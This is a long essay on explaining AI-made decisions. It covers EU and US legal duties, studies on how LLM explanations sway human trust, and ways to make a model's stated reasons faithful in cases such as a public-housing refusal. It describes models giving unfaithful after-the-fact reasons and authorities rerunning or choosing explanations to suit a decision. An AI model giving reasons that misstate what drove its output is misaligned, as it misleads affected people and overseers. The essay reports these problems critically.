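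This is a reading of the text, not an official position. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the changed dates in detail, doesn't discuss Article 86. For now, anyone who needs an explanation of an automated decision would do better to rely on the GDPR. The GDPR may change too, because the Omnibus was one part of a larger package, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the rest is not yet law.

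Where Article 86 does apply, it requires an explanation of the model's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation has to describe the model's role, because the model has no information about matters such as whether an employee read its recommendation or how often employees overrule it. The model could draft the explanation of the main elements, but if a person made the final choice, that person's reasons belong there too.

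Article 86 looks more weakly enforced than much of the Act. The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain provisions, but Article 86 isn't one of them. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement, and anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

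The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness (the commentary's example is the age of a car), but doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

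The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these requirements to complex algorithms in two circulars published in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders can't use a system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, or tick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of both circulars before relying on them. The requirements come from the statute and the regulation, so they apply with or without the circulars.

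A specific self-explanation can still break this rule. If an applicant's writing style was a main reason for the refusal, a letter that mentions only her low income would be inaccurate, however sensible it sounded. The letter can cite her income only if it actually counted in the decision, and the lender can't establish that by asking the model. The American duty is in some respects easier to check than the European one, because a short list of factors is easier to test than a general account of a procedure.

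### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

The laws assume that an explanation will help its reader judge the decision. Experiments with readers have found little evidence of this when the reader can't check the answer independently.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people in the United States saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

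In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows the AUC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). The models' own confidence comes from their token probabilities.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
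| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers to trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models had varying levels of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy for that reason alone.

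In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest replies, about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

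Both scores are low partly because the study showed each question with both confident and unconfident wording, regardless of how sure the model was, so the wording often misled people. This happened at every length, so the comparison between lengths is still fair.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who wants readers to trust an answer to the right degree should therefore consider stating the model's uncertainty before adding more reasons. But the researchers selected these ratings from existing data rather than running a new test, and people's own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

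Most participants could not have made much use of better information. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Arguments for and against everyday answers

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist bad explanations when the question is about everyday life. It used 100 commonsense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the accepted answer, and did the same for a wrong answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The experiment collected 3,000 new human ratings and took the ratings without arguments from an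 earlier study.

The gaps below are calculated from the published averages.

| Argument shown | Social questions: right answer, wrong answer, gap | General knowledge: right answer, wrong answer, gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10, 2.34, 1.76 | 4.35, 2.41, 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84, 2.81, 1.03 | 3.91, 2.86, 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72, 1.85, 0.87 | 3.28, 1.96, 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36, 2.39, 0.97 | 3.70, 2.24, 1.46 |

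Every kind of argument brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible, but they also made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious, but they didn't test this. Some of the drop could also come from differences between the people in the two studies, and for the social questions the overall change with favourable arguments was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

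Presenting both sides, a common remedy for one-sided explanations, didn't restore the gap. The arguments contained no new evidence about the question, only circumstances that might make an answer more or less likely, such as a glass bouncing because it lands on a trampoline. Readers who give weight to such possibilities will tend to move towards the middle of the scale.

Arguments also changed the ratings that seventeen language models gave the same answers. Favourable arguments raised the OpenAI models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.88 points on the social questions and 1.03 on general knowledge, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. Unlike people, the models also rated right answers higher after a favourable argument, but the gap between right and wrong answers still shrank. A model that reviews another model's decisions could therefore be misled by the explanations, as people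 can. Having the reviewing model decide before it sees the explanation may help.

### Explanations written to support wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used deliberately misleading explanations. A Llama model wrote explanations of 75 to 200 words for right and wrong answers to exam questions, using various styles of argument. The 205 participants each saw ten right answers and thirty wrong ones, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and said what they based their trust on.

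People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on what they already knew, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations keep people's trust in wrong answers high. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody rated the answers without an explanation. People who know nothing about a subject can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and would probably trust both equally without an explanation. Participants who knew the subject were also more likely to say they had relied on their knowledge, so they differed from those who didn't know it in more than how they used the explanation. Showing some participants only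 the answers would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of not knowing the subject.

The result does show that the explanations failed to warn people who relied on them, which an explanation should do if it is meant to help readers trust the system to the right degree. But Fan and colleagues had also removed the explanations that looked least trustworthy beforehand, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

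Explanations with citations or statistics in a neutral tone tended to attract the most trust. The ranking of particular combinations is less certain, because the four features could combine in 126 ways. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination got about 65 ratings, only about 16 of them for right answers. The general finding is still a useful warning, because an organisation might ask a model for citations and a neutral tone to make its refusal letters look professional.

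Fan and colleagues measured what people said about their trust, not whether they acted on the answers. But their result agrees with Hong and Roth's finding that volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations and hardly any more accurate.

### Should AI systems have to be explainable?

The usual case for explainability is that people shouldn't have to accept a decision they can't examine. If they are given a reason, they can dispute it, and a manager or judge can check it. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the need to dispute decisions when it linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. Explanations also help organisations, because a stated reason can reveal that a system is using the wrong rule before the error shows up in statistics.

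The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that where our knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it reaches its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding why it helps. They rely on trials that show whether a treatment works. Medicine also has a long history of convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

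The experiments on readers strengthen London's argument. If people can't use an explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones, then requiring one won't give them a better basis for trust, and they would learn more from a tested error rate. This objection applies especially to self-explanations, because a model can write a good one for a right or a wrong answer.

But London's argument works only if there is an agreed way to find out whether the system was right. A later test can often confirm or refute a diagnosis, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and no test can establish whether a hospital stay should excuse a late return. In such cases, accuracy mostly measures how well the system agrees with earlier decisions, which may be the ones people want to challenge.

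An error rate describes a group of cases, so even if a system is right 97% of the time, the people in the other 3% still need a way to show that their decisions were wrong. An explanation helps them only if it correctly identifies something they can dispute, so explanations have to be tested for accuracy, just as decisions do. Requiring explanations and requiring tests are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests. An untested explanation from a language model gives the person affected very little more than an unexplained refusal would, and it may make them less likely to object.

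## How to arrange a decision so that its explanation can be relied on

Suppose a family in the United States applies for public housing. They own a house two hours from where the parents work, and federal rules bar families who own a home that is suitable for them to live in. Deciding whether this house is suitable takes judgement. The housing authority asks a language model whether to approve the application, the model replies DENY, and the family wants to know why.

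If the authority runs the model again to ask for reasons, the request may change the answer, and the explanation would then be for a decision the authority didn't make. The authority can avoid this by asking for reasons at the start and treating that run as the decision, but this solves only half of the problem.

### Explaining the wrong decision

Suppose the model denies the application in 60% of direct runs and in 30% of runs that ask for reasons. If the authority gets a direct denial and then runs the model again to ask for reasons, there is a 70% chance that the reply will argue for admitting the family. If staff discard that reply and try again until they get a denial, the family receives a letter based on a result that occurs in only 30% of the runs that ask for reasons, and has no way of knowing this.

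The authority can hide the disagreement by telling the model that it denied the application and asking why. The explanation will then nearly always match the decision. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces such an explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may not use whatever led to the decision.

Two runs can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, one because of the number of bedrooms and another because of the commute.

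The objection has limits. Both runs use the same model and the same file, so their causes probably overlap. If the house were plainly suitable, both would probably deny the application for that reason. The objection is also weaker for models whose choices hardly changed when they were asked to explain them, such as several of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. The important test is whether changing the facts has a similar effect under both prompts. If moving the house next door to the parents' workplace raises the denial rate by about as much under both, an explanation from one is decent evidence about the other, at least for the commute, but an authority shouldn't assume this without testing it.

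### Making the explained run the decision

In many legal systems, courts must give reasons for their judgments, partly because writing the reasons can change the result. A judge who has to explain her decision may reach a different one than if she only had to vote. Judges sometimes change their minds when they find they can't write a convincing opinion for the result they had in mind. Few people think this makes their reasons worthless. The housing authority can likewise have the model write its reasons before its verdict, and treat that verdict as the decision.

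There is now only one decision for the explanation to be about. The verdict the model would have given without reasons has no more standing than a judge's first impression. If the model gives different verdicts with and without reasons, the authority still has to find out which way it decides better, but the difference no longer undermines the explanation.

Knowing that an explanation belongs to a particular decision doesn't settle whether its reasons caused that decision. Experiments by Cox and colleagues suggested that a model may lean towards an answer before it writes any reasons. If the family's surname made the model lean towards denial and it then wrote about the number of bedrooms, the explanation would belong to that decision but still be unfaithful, because it left out the surname.

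One can raise the same doubt about judges, but courts have safeguards that don't depend on knowing what the judge was thinking. A higher court can check whether the judge's reasons support the result, and lawyers can cite those reasons in later cases. A model that starts each case in a new conversation isn't bound by anything it wrote in the last one.

Another run of the same case could also produce a different decision from the binding one. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 310 requests written as close calls under nine real policies, such as refund and warranty terms. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times, and on 65 of them it approved in some runs and denied in others. The authority therefore has to settle in advance which run counts. If staff can rerun a case because the reasons look awkward,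 they are again choosing an explanation to suit a decision.

### Five arrangements and their costs

| Arrangement | What it secures | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-first, and that run is binding | The explanation belongs to the decision | Longer replies, and worse answers on some tasks | Swapping in different reasons leaves the verdict unchanged |
| Direct answer, with reasons added later | The request for reasons can't affect the decision | The text can't have caused the verdict | The model defends the opposite verdict just as well |
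| An inspectable rule or model decides, and the language model describes it | Anyone can check how the decision came about | Someone has to build and maintain the rule | The applicant fixes everything in the letter and is refused again |
| Changing the facts and running the case again | Evidence of which changes alter the verdict | Many runs, covering only the facts someone thought to change | Irrelevant changes alter the verdict too |
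| No claim to explain | The authority claims nothing false about the cause | The applicant has little to dispute | Staff or applicants treat generated text as the reasons anyway |

An authority can combine these. Changing the facts, for example, is a useful check on any of the others.

**Binding reasons.** The authority can strengthen a reason-first run by splitting it into two steps, in which the model first writes notes and then gives a verdict based on them, as in the locked-notes method of Tapwal and colleagues. When they rewrote one of the summaries in a more assertive tone, 48% to 67% of explanations from the ordinary prompt used language that suited that tone, compared with 18% to 26% from locked notes. The method needs extra calls to the model.

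Telling a model to use only its notes doesn't ensure that it does. The authority could enforce this by giving the second call the notes and the rules but not the application. The surname could then affect the verdict only by changing the notes, which are short enough for a caseworker to compare with the file. The authority would need to test this arrangement too, because the second call can't recover anything the first leaves out.

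An explanation added after a decision can still be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends separate tools that approximate how a medical system behaves, such as maps of the parts of an X-ray that influenced it. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had such maps. It also argues that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

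But a radiologist can look at the X-ray and wants the system to be right. The housing authority may want to defend its refusal, while the family wants to overturn it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when interests conflict like this, whoever provides the explanation has many to choose from and can pick one that suits them without anyone noticing. This is easy with self-explanations, since an authority could generate ten letters and send the one hardest to dispute.

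Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a footnote. In their example, a manager says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of budget, but he is really worried about his own role. Lack of budget may be a good justification, but finding the money wouldn't change his decision. An explanation that justifies a refusal may be useless to someone who wants to know what to do next.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sets a sensible standard, which is that the explanation should do better than one from someone who knows only the case and the verdict. The authority could test this by giving both to a different model and asking it for reasons. If that model's letters are just as convincing and help readers predict decisions just as well, these qualities aren't evidence that the original letters describe how the decision was made. An easier check is to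 tell the original model that it approved the family and see whether it defends that decision with equal confidence.

**Changing the facts.** *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) calls a stated factor necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing other changeable information would preserve the output. The distinction matters when a case has several reasons for refusal. Suppose the house is clearly suitable and the family's assets also exceed the $100,000 limit, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The family would still be refused if only the house were removed or only the assets were lowered, so someone who changes one fact at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The authority should therefore also change facts in combination.

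If the model's stated reason is that something is missing, the authority can supply it and ask again. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using small open models that chose between options described in short profiles. When a model said it rejected an option because the profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence containing one or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

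The results were mixed. In one comparison, with 387 items and three models, cases where only the missing fact drew the model to the option were 3.57 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or when there were six options instead of four. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence drew the model more when it was added to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. An authority that adds proof of the commute and sees the verdict change should therefore check whether adding an irrelevant page also changes it.

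About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A caseworker can catch these errors by reading the file.

Changing the inputs can also reveal causes outside the request itself. Some systems show the model similar past cases to keep its decisions consistent. Yao and colleagues changed the recorded decisions in three near-identical past cases from DENY to APPROVE and left everything else the same. Approvals rose by 41.7 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the effect was 43 points for near-identical cases and 9 points for cases based on a different request.

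The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker next to good ones. In one printed example, the model's reason mentioned "similar past cases", but a customer reading it couldn't have known that changing three words in the database would have reversed the decision.

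The authority can admit that it doesn't know how the model reached its decision, and instead give the family the rules, the facts on file, the system's tested error rate and a person to complain to. This is honest, but it may not satisfy a legal duty to give reasons, and it leaves the family guessing about what to dispute. It works better when the model only makes a recommendation and a caseworker decides and gives her own reasons.

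### Letting an inspectable rule decide

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can follow. Interpretable models have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules. One of her examples predicts rearrest from three rules about age, sex and past offences. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

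A program can find such a list by searching for the one that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three.

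Rudin also claims that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equal to the model and could replace it. This argument applies only to explanations meant to reproduce all of the model's outputs. A statement about one decision, such as "the verdict would have been different if the house had one bedroom", can leave out nearly everything about the model and still be true.

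Her stronger argument is that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. She suggests we can expect this elsewhere because, if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

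That evidence comes mostly from data already arranged in meaningful columns. People use language models largely for input such as a letter about a difficult commute, which a list of three rules can't process. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies may earn less from a model that anyone can copy.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. Her weaker proposal is to require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This seems hard to object to, since an organisation that has never tried an interpretable model can't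 know how much accuracy it gains from its black box.

Her approach suits benefits decisions especially well because the law already sets the rules, so there is often nothing to predict. A program could apply the asset limit and the other fixed rules, and the language model could judge only whether the house is suitable. The authority would then know every reason for the refusal and would need to test the model's explanation for just one finding. It might also have the model write the letter to the family, but the model can make mistakes in the letter even when a program makes the whole decision.

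### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well language models explain refusals made by exact rule systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explains that the assets exceed $100,000 and cites the right regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but is refused because it still owns the home.

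| What the family changes | Assets over the limit? | Owns a suitable home? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Assets only | No | Yes | Refused |
| House only | Yes | No | Refused |
| Both | No | No | Admitted, if nothing else bars it |

The explanation was true and named a rule that applied, but it gave no recourse. Arunkumar V counts an explanation as giving recourse if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved, without changing what the person is asking for.

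To pass this test, an explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family's two reasons share no fact, so citing a fact from only one is never enough. If the reasons do share a fact, changing that fact can remove them all. For example, if two rules both refuse access to people outside a certain group, joining the group removes both reasons.

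Most of the rules in the study don't share facts in this way. The rules came from seven systems: two policies for access to documents and code, two for checking software before it runs, and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. The exception was the policy for access to code, where the reasons shared a fact about the person's role.

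Arunkumar V drew 420 refusals from these systems, half with several reasons and half with one. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations, five per prompt, though the larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. The usual prompt contained the policy, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts cited in each explanation, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. The automated results agreed with Arunkumar V's hand labels about recourse 95% of the time on a set of 200 explanations.

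When a refusal has several reasons, checking that an explanation is true doesn't show whether it is useful. If a family was refused because of both its assets and its house, a letter that names only the assets passes the check but leaves out something the family needs to know. On refusals like this, checking whether an explanation named a reason that had actually applied separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. On refusals with a single reason, the AUC was 0.93 for the smaller open models, because the true reason was all the applicant needed.

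Under the housing rules, 99% of the 11 smaller models' explanations of multi-reason refusals named a reason that applied, but only 20% gave recourse. Although 76% named at least two reasons, naming two isn't enough when three or four apply.

Language models that graded the explanations also had trouble judging whether the reasons were correct, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An authority that reviews its letters should therefore ask the reviewer whether the applicant would succeed after making the changes, and test the reviewer on cases with known answers.

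Stronger models gave recourse far more often, and so did weaker models when prompted to list every rule that caused the refusal.

| Models | Explanations giving recourse, usual prompt | When asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% | 55% to 91% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% | 84% to 98% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% | 96% to 99% |

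These figures cover refusals with several reasons. Gemma-3-12B improved the most, from 23% to 84%. But the smaller models' explanations got longer and usually included more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Extended reasoning also helped, raising the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But refusals with four or more reasons remained difficult. The leading models gave recourse in 84% of these cases on average, and the smaller models did so in only 43%, even when asked for every rule.

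Asking three of the smaller models what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Giving them the full list of reasons, computed from the rules, worked much better, and on average 95% of their explanations then included recourse. A housing authority whose program applies the rules can easily supply this list, then check that every reason appears in the letter.

The recourse figures overstate how good the advice is, because an explanation passes if some change to the cited facts would work, even if it suggests the wrong one. When Arunkumar V made the changes that the three smaller models proposed, the changes worked for only 17% to 21% of explanations. In another test, 13 models, including two leading ones, addressed the applicant directly, and their advice worked between 8% and 56% of the time. Nobody checked by hand how well the software had read the proposed changes, so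 these figures are less certain.

The study also counts every possible combination of facts equally, so it doesn't show how many real applicants have several reasons against them. It assumes that each fact can change without affecting the others, but a family that sells its house receives money that may count towards the asset limit. Some applicants can't change the outcome, for instance because they are on a sex-offender register for life. A letter should tell them so, but the study didn't measure whether the models' explanations did.

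### What to record

Suppose the authority uses the combined design, in which a program applies the rules and a language model judges the house. In the binding run, which is reason-first, the model finds the house suitable because it has enough bedrooms. The authority should be able to produce a record like this one (the figures are invented).

| Item | Entry for the family |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | A program applied the admission rules, and a language model judged whether the house was suitable |
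| Prompt and format | Full prompt, including the system prompt and any past cases shown; reason-first; model version and temperature |
| Repeated runs | One binding run found the house suitable; 8 of 10 later runs agreed |
| Noise floor | On 200 past applications, two identical runs disagreed 4% of the time with the direct prompt and 6% with the reason-first prompt |
| Flip rate | Direct and reason-first runs disagreed 13% of the time |
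| Faithfulness test | With one bedroom instead of three, 9 of 10 runs found the house unsuitable; with an irrelevant edit, 2 of 10 did |
| Completeness | The program found two reasons for refusal, and the letter contains both |
| Claim | The exact wording sent to the family |

Switching between the two prompts changed the answer much more often than rerunning either one did, so the authority couldn't use the direct prompt for the decision and the reason-first prompt for the explanation. The reason-first run is binding, so for this family it matters more how often later runs agreed with it. If they had split five to five, the finding would have depended on chance, and a caseworker should have decided it.

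The letter should claim only what the record supports. For the refusal as a whole, it could read: "We refused your application for two reasons. Your assets are over $100,000, and you own a home that we consider suitable for your family. Either reason is enough for a refusal, so you would need to change both." The letter should also avoid vague conditions. In the study by Hong and Roth, an explanation with the phrase "if all conditions align" gave readers no rule they could apply when one of the conditions changed.

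To explain the model's part, the letter could add: "A language model judged whether your home was suitable. It gave the number of bedrooms as its reason, and in our tests, changing that number usually changed its finding. Other facts may also have influenced it." If the authority asked for reasons only after the decision and ran no tests, an accurate letter would say: "A language model wrote this explanation after the decision. We do not know whether it describes how the decision was reached."
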